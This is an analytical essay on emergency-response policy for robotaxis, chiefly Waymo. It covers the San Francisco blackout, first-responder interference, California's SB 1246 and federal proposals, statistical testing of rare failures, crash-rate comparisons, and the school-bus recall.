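Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive. An earlier version of a California bill would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles, but according to the California Legislature, amendments changed this to one for every five. With 200 remote workers, the company in the example would easily handle the blackout, but on a normal day those workers would be busy about 4 percent of the time. On-call staff would cost less, but the queue would grow while they logged in.

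Having vehicles send fewer requests works better, provided they don't need the answers. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives its vehicles more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking regions is probably the best single improvement, but it addresses only a cause the company has anticipated. An earthquake or thick smoke could cause a surge of different requests.

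Letting a car proceed after a fixed wait works whatever the cause, but it removes the remote check just when conditions are unusual. In the example, about 60 cars a minute would cross without an answer from an agent. If one in 10,000 of those crossings went dangerously wrong, the fleet would have a dangerous crossing about every three hours. Waymo's record that evening is too small to rule out such a rate. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but even if none of those crossings went wrong, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,300. Agents had also confirmed some of the crossings, so the record includes fewer that were made without a check.

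A safer version would let the car leave the junction without an answer, though not necessarily by crossing it. It could turn right, if that is clear, and park. Similarly, if nobody responds to a request from one of Aurora's lorries, for whatever reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's vehicles can also pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. In the blackout, however, cars kept waiting for agents who were too busy to answer. A policy should treat a long wait for an answer like a lost connection, and the vehicle should send its request before it enters the junction.

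Companies also need staff who only answer calls from first responders. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from vehicles had delayed answers on the hotline too. The 31 calls came over about five hours, or about one every ten minutes. Two or three dedicated staff could probably have answered most of them promptly.

Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritizing problems and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative couldn't tell the hearing how many people the company had added. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote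 assistance. A regulator could start by asking each company for the four figures needed for the calculation in the queue example.

### Getting in the way at emergency scenes

Blackouts are rare, but fires and crashes happen every day. When a Waymo vehicle is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the vehicle's outside speaker and microphone. A remote agent may then be able to reposition the vehicle. If not, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can move it. Each step takes a crew member away from the emergency. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had already pointed out that eye contact, simple gestures and a conversation on the spot are much faster than these substitutes.

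On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning a defect in what the system can do, even if every part works as designed.

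TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* connects the letter mainly with Waymo, though the letter doesn't name the company. The article cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo vehicle. In June, an officer moved another Waymo vehicle that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

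Morrison wanted to hear the developers' solutions in meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. The letter did not request a written reply, so it gave the public no way to learn what each company promised. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that Waymo declined to comment and that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem.

The regulator then supported the industry while planning more oversight. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in a July 30 package, the regulator allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, advanced the planned national performance standard, and invited comments on new guidance about first responders and remote assistance. None of these measures yet requires companies to keep their vehicles out of a fire crew's way.

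### What California, Texas and Congress ask for

California has gone furthest in regulating emergency response. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the duties that took effect there on July 1, 2026, and those in Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30.

| Rules | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
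| California, current rules | In force since July 1, 2026 | A person answers emergency calls within 30 seconds. Every vehicle has a two-way voice link. The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an electronic order |
| California, Senate Bill 1246 | Operative from July 1, 2028 | The company also sends a technician to a stuck vehicle immediately, tells local authorities where its vehicles are during a fleetwide failure, and keeps enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions |
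| Federal AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Proposed | A 30-second hotline, compliance within two minutes with orders to avoid an area, and minimum performance standards within two years |

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call, but it only guarantees that somebody answers. A deputy fire chief told the San Francisco hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle, and then the crew has to do it. As Legal 500 describes the two-minute rule, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave, but a vehicle boxed in by traffic could take much longer to get out.

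Senate Bill 1246 fills part of this gap by requiring companies to send technicians who can drive or tow the vehicle away. Companies previously had no duty to send anyone, as Conklin (2026) points out on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. An earlier draft would have required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in 90 percent of cases. The law, as Legal 500 summarises it, requires companies to dispatch technicians immediately and to have enough communications capacity, instead of a fixed staffing ratio. That capacity doesn't help much if too few people are there to use it, so the state will need to check staffing as well.

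The law lets cities seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. The 30-minute threshold seems too high. A patient whose heart has stopped can die in a few minutes, but a company whose vehicle delayed an ambulance for 29 minutes would owe nothing under this provision.

The law also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. An analysis by the California State Assembly distinguished remote assistance from remote driving, so the rule may not apply to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, whose role had prompted much of the public argument.

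Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill would impose rigid requirements just as the state's motor vehicle department was finishing its own rules, after three rounds of public comment. The objection is reasonable for a staffing ratio, which would become outdated as vehicles need less help. It is weaker for the time limits, because a blocked fire engine needs the road cleared no matter how good the software becomes.

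Texas has also acted after robotaxis blocked first responders. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the state's new rules will require licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets. A response plan will help more if it commits the company to response times and staff numbers that somebody can check.

The federal bill would apply California's time limits nationwide and allow orders that close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours. According to Legal 500, Congress is unlikely to act on it this session, though it could become part of a larger transport bill.

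### When an officer's signal contradicts the rules

Suppose an officer waves a vehicle through a red light. The default of obeying officers is only useful if the vehicle recognises them reliably.

The software will probably mistake other people for police officers more often than anyone deliberately tricks it. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of officers who are directing traffic and mistakes only one in 1,000 other people for an officer. If a fleet passes 1,000 people hailing taxis, waving to friends or unloading vans for every officer directing traffic, about half of the people it identifies as officers will not be officers.

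The vehicle should therefore ask for more evidence when a mistaken response would do more harm:

- *Stopping, slowing down or staying out of a street.* The vehicle can obey almost anyone, because a mistake usually costs only time.
- *Passing a red light or crossing a solid line.* The vehicle should have good evidence that the person is directing traffic, such as a uniform together with cones or a parked police car. It should move slowly and still give way to anyone in its path.
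- *Driving towards oncoming traffic where the view is blocked, or unlocking the doors.* A remote agent should confirm the order first, using the cameras and the voice link.

Even stopping for a raised hand needs an exception, because the person may be an attacker. A remote agent should decide when the exception applies, as after a collision, so the passenger needs a quick way to reach one.

If an agent and an officer disagree, the vehicle should usually follow whichever of them wants it to stop, because either may know of a danger the other has missed, such as a gas leak that no camera shows or a child behind the officer. If stopping is dangerous, for instance because the vehicle is blocking an ambulance, the agent should talk to the officer over the voice link and normally defer to the officer's view of the scene.

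Electronic orders need stronger protection than gestures do, because a forged order could clear a company's whole fleet out of a district or stop it from serving a hospital, while an impostor in the street can mislead only the cars that pass. The company should accept electronic orders only from systems whose identity it can verify, and each order should expire unless the authority renews it. It also seems wise to let these orders keep vehicles out of an area but never send them to a particular place, so that a forger couldn't use them to block a street.

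Waymo encrypts the link between its vehicles and its staff, and its agents must prove their identity before they log in, but neither measure shows whether a caller who claims to be a firefighter is one. If the caller wants a car moved a few metres out of the way, the agent should agree as soon as the cameras show the path is clear. If the caller asks for control of the car, the agent can look for a uniform and a fire engine on camera, or check with the dispatch centre. The check has to be quick, because a real firefighter may be waiting to get past.

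## Testing the policy and revising it after incidents

A company that has written an emergency policy must still find out whether its vehicles follow it. Before launch, it can only test them and argue from the results. Incidents on the road later show some of what the tests missed, and people can then deliberate again, this time about something that has happened. Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 and 2026 involved both stages. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped.

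### A safety case for one rule

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicles illegally pass a school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. Part of an illustrative safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the bus and its stop signals | Recorded encounters that people have checked, including buses approached from side streets | Bus models or light patterns missing from the recordings |
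| Once stopped, it stays stopped until the signals end | Track tests and simulations with long stops and impatient traffic | Another goal, such as making way for other vehicles, outranks the rule |
| A mistaken remote agent can't release it | Tests in which the agent gives a wrong answer | The vehicle trusts the agent over its own sensors |
| The evidence applies to the software now on the road | A rerun of every test for each release | An update to some other part changes how the vehicle behaves near buses |

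The rates in the first three rows can be added together. If the vehicle misses the signals in at most 4 of 100,000 encounters, drives off early in at most 3 and follows a wrong answer in at most 2, it passes at most 9 buses in 100,000 encounters. This limit holds even if the failures are related, because any overlap lowers the total. The last row has no rate, but if it is false, the other figures apply to software that is no longer in use.

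Such an argument can mislead by leaving something out. This one doesn't cover a vehicle that detects the signals but is going too fast to stop, and readers might miss that gap because the four rows are well supported. Vague wording can also mislead, since the claim that a vehicle "stops for school buses" would be true of one that stops and then drives past.

The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. For example, 10,000 images from 50 encounters are closer to 50 pieces of evidence than to 10,000. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 for which the text has no specific assessment. The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle approved, so a reviewer should start with the third column and look for evidence that the claims are false.

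### Comparison with an attentive driver

A fixed target works less well for dangers that somebody else creates, because no driver could avoid some of those crashes. Waymo (2022) instead compares its vehicles with NIEON, a simulated human driver who is non-impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. No real driver is always attentive, so this is a higher standard than average human driving.

The difficulty is deciding how quickly the model driver responds. A fixed reaction time needs a moment at which to start the clock, which is easy to choose when a car runs a red light but not when one slowly edges out of a side street. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a solution by Engström and colleagues. The clock starts when something first contradicts what a driver would expect, and the driver responds as surprising evidence accumulates. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing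 of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses a straight line for this:

response time = constant + multiple × time the evidence takes to build up

Suppose the model driver's response time is a constant 0.4 seconds plus 0.8 times the time the evidence takes to build up. The driver then responds after 0.6 seconds if the evidence builds up in 0.25 seconds, and after 2 seconds if it builds up in 2 seconds. Waymo makes the test stricter or more lenient by changing the constant, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower group of drivers. An outsider who wants to judge a result should therefore ask which constant Waymo used.

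In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with one of the original drivers replaced by either Waymo's software or a model of a human driver. In 16 cases, the replacement had to respond urgently to someone else's unexpected action. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent. The model driver avoided 10 and reduced the estimated risk by 84 percent.

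All four researchers worked for Waymo. The two drivers' collision results differed in only two cases, and if the drivers were equally good, both cases would favour Waymo by chance one time in four. Waymo's software also did better on injury risk in every case, which is stronger evidence but depends on how well the researchers estimated injuries.

Scanlon and colleagues gave the model driver the Waymo vehicle's own speed and position up to the start of the conflict. They did this deliberately, to isolate the emergency response. But it means that the test can't detect a vehicle that approaches too fast. Waymo's estimate that an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph came from such a model. If that driver also approached at 17 mph, braked at 8 m/s² and had a response time of *t* seconds, the distance available was:

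7.6 × t + 1.16 metres

From 10 mph, the same driver would need this distance to stop:

4.5 × t + 1.25 metres

The second distance is shorter for any response time above about 0.03 seconds. A driver with the same reactions who approached at 10 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her if she had appeared at the same distance.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* gives the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which can be used to estimate how many crashes Waymo had. The intervals below, calculated from those estimates, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact.

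| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human figures are estimates, however. Waymo raises the number of human injury crashes because people are thought not to report 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction would be about 73 percent. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as the time of day, and that the areas have almost no snow.

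An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. It examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). Clubic reports that the institute also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

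Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, nevertheless warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Koopman thinks combined figures can be used as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Raw counts, on the other hand, can overstate the danger. Infobae mentions 797 Waymo crashes reported in six months, but the federal definition of a crash includes any physical contact.

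An average can also hide large differences between types of crash. In Waymo's data to December 2025, its vehicles had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 44 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Rare emergencies have little effect on the average injury crash rate, so a company could publish an excellent average even if its policy for one kind of emergency failed every time. Suppose an emergency occurs once in a million miles, the vehicle always handles it badly, and somebody is hurt one time in ten. Waymo's rate would rise from about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles to 0.78, which is still 79 percent below the human rate.

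This happened in a milder form in Austin. When FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported the violations, Waymo replied that its vehicles had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians". Illegally passing a bus doesn't count as a crash unless the vehicle hits somebody, so the figure didn't measure whether the vehicles obeyed the rule.

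### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

A company can test the rule directly by counting failures. If a vehicle fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent level is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. The earlier estimate for Waymo's 7,000 dark traffic signals in San Francisco comes from the same formula.

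Small tests can mislead because they can easily miss rare failures. In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the cars had approached the buses 200 times without a mistake, that would have ruled out only failure rates above 1.5 percent. With a true failure rate of one in 1,000, a test of that size would find no failures 82 percent of the time. The district's transport director said that Waymo vehicles committed two or three more violations after the test.

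The trials also have to be independent and resemble real traffic. Two hundred approaches to the same buses in one car park all have the same light and road surface, with no children present. After each software update, someone also has to decide how many earlier trials still count. Starting again from zero every time would be strictest, but a company that updates its software every few weeks might then never finish the trials.

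Waymo says its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would reach 30,000 in ten weeks. But those encounters involve real children, so most of the testing has to happen elsewhere first.

### What simulation adds and assumes

A company can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times in simulation without endangering anyone. Engineers can make the road wetter or the response slower, and compare two versions of the software on the same events. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo combines simulation with structured tests and experience on the road.

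But 30,000 clean simulations show a low failure rate only in scenes like the simulated ones. Suppose one real encounter in 500 includes something the simulator lacks, such as an unusual pattern of flashing lights. However many simulations the company runs, the failure rate on the road could still be about one in 500. Waymo later collected data with the Austin district on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

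Another limit of reconstructed crashes is that they show how a vehicle copes with mistakes that human drivers make, but not with mistakes peculiar to software. For example, testers working from records of human crashes would not think to check whether a car stops for a school bus and then drives past it to get out of its way.

The draft UN guidance includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Engineers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of a track test before anyone runs the test. If the simulated car stops a metre earlier than the real one, they know the size of at least one error. They should also test the simulator on scenes that were not used to build it.

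### The school-bus recall

Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, the software classified some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as obstructions, and they drove on while the bus's signals were still active. This account comes from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

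The first event Waymo later traced to the fault was on September 22, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo vehicle stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

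Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee approved releasing a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, finishing the whole fleet 56 days after the first known event.

The violations continued, and on November 20 the Austin district complained of five since November 5, when Waymo had told it that updates were in place. Some of those may have involved vehicles that had not yet received the fix, but FOX 7 Austin lists others on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the December 19 video, in which a vehicle slows but does not fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

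Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall, after considering how often human drivers illegally pass buses. The company filed the recall on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every vehicle already had the fix by then, so the recall changed no software.

The fault described in the filing probably wasn't the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the Austin district alone had documented 19 incidents by early December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools recorded nine violations in a count that began in May 2025, months before the faulty release.

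The incident on January 12 had a different cause. A Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus in Austin and asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software fix for the first fault couldn't have prevented this. In the illustrative safety case, the August release invalidated the second claim, and the agent's answer invalidated the third.

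The NTSB announced its own investigation on January 23. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query isn't a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

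Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and police may not learn of a violation unless a camera records it.

Both sides made comparisons with human drivers. Waymo said it was confident that its vehicles were safer around school buses, and the district had issued more than 7,000 violations in total, compared with Waymo's 24. A police official answered that about 98 percent of drivers who received one violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Neither figure is a rate, so comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Comparing how they learn would require treating a fleet running one program more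 like a single driver.

### A procedure for revising the policy

A company should review a fixed rule after a single violation, even one that caused no crash or injury, because the rule was supposed to apply every time. It should review the choices left to the vehicle when near misses increase or when schools and emergency services complain more often.

Near misses can be informative. Research presented to the UN group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, used data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Such measures could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but they would miss a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus at a safe distance from everyone.

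Reporting to regulators should cover rule violations as well as crashes. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the federal reporting requirement covers crashes, which helps explain why NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with a media report. The draft UN guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. A regulator could add violations of a short list of rules, along with the number of times vehicles encountered situations where each rule applied, so that outsiders can calculate a violation rate.

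Engineers should find the cause of an incident before changing the rule, but this may take longer with some software. Japan told the UN group that end-to-end systems make it harder to reproduce events and find their root cause. If engineers can't explain an incident, they should record that and treat similar situations as unsolved, even if retraining makes that particular failure disappear.

The person on duty should be able to tighten a rule immediately, for example by keeping vehicles away from a street. Loosening a rule should require a committee that includes someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule. A change to who bears the risk should also go to the public authority that approved the policy.

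It is less clear whether the authority should approve every update. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through companies' internal processes, including how they control changes. This would avoid approving each model again and let companies correct faults faster. But the August 2025 update unintentionally changed how vehicles behaved near school buses. A reasonable compromise is to require companies to rerun the tests for every fixed rule before each release and to let the authority inspect the results.

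A quick patch needs those tests more than an ordinary update does, because people have had less time to think about it. Waymo's fix makes the software keep the vehicle stopped for a school bus even when that holds up other vehicles, so engineers would have to test what happens if an ambulance comes up behind it. They should then install the patch on a small part of the fleet and check for both the old failure and new harm, such as needless stops. If vehicles had passed one stopped school bus in 500 before the patch, the company would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure to show that the rate had fallen.

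### When to restrict driving instead

A temporary limit on driving is better than a patch when the dangerous conditions are easy to recognise in advance and either nobody understands the cause yet or a fix will take weeks. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, while it was still developing a remedy for software that allowed vehicles to drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo also restricted freeway driving because of the fault that let vehicles enter closed construction zones.

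The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., more than eight hours a day. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that, according to the district, Waymo "refused to cease operations".

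Such a pause could also lead to more crashes. Suppose human drivers would have driven an extra 100,000 miles a week because of it. By Waymo's figures for Austin up to December 2025, its vehicles had 0.65 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.34. The pause would then have caused about one extra injury crash every four weeks. If the insurance institute's less favourable result for Austin is closer to the truth, the pause might have caused none. Even if keeping the vehicles running does protect other road users, that doesn't obviously justify exposing children to an unlawful risk that their parents have asked the company to stop.

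A narrower limit would have avoided much of this conflict. The district knows when and where its buses stop, so Waymo could have kept its vehicles off those streets for a few minutes at a time. It could also have required any vehicle that still met a stopped bus to wait until the bus moved off, regardless of a remote agent's instructions.

The company should publish each limit and the conditions for lifting it. When it changes a rule, it should publish the old and new versions, the cause of the incident, the numbers of failures and encounters before and after the change, and any objections it overruled. It can leave out passengers' identities and details that would help someone interfere with a vehicle. Waymo already publishes the report number for each of its crashes so that other researchers can check its crash rates, and it could do the same for violations.

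### Rules written for the last accident

Delaying a correction exposes more people to a known fault, but a rule written just after watching a video of a child in front of a robotaxi may fit that video too closely. The fix Waymo described concerns school buses, but the same feature might also have moved a vehicle that should have stayed still for a police officer or someone on a crosswalk. Reviewers should describe the fault in general terms, such as "another goal overrode a duty to remain stopped", and look for other places it could occur.

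A rule can also become too broad. If vehicles had to wait behind every stationary bus, they would block traffic at ordinary bus stops. Precautions can outlast their purpose too, as Waymo's remote check at dark traffic signals did. The check caused long delays during the San Francisco blackout.

When the company finds a fault, it should restrict the vehicles at once, in a way that it can easily reverse, and take more time to decide on a permanent rule. Each temporary restriction should have an expiry date, perhaps six months later. By then, the company will have far more encounters to learn from, and somebody will have to justify keeping the restriction.
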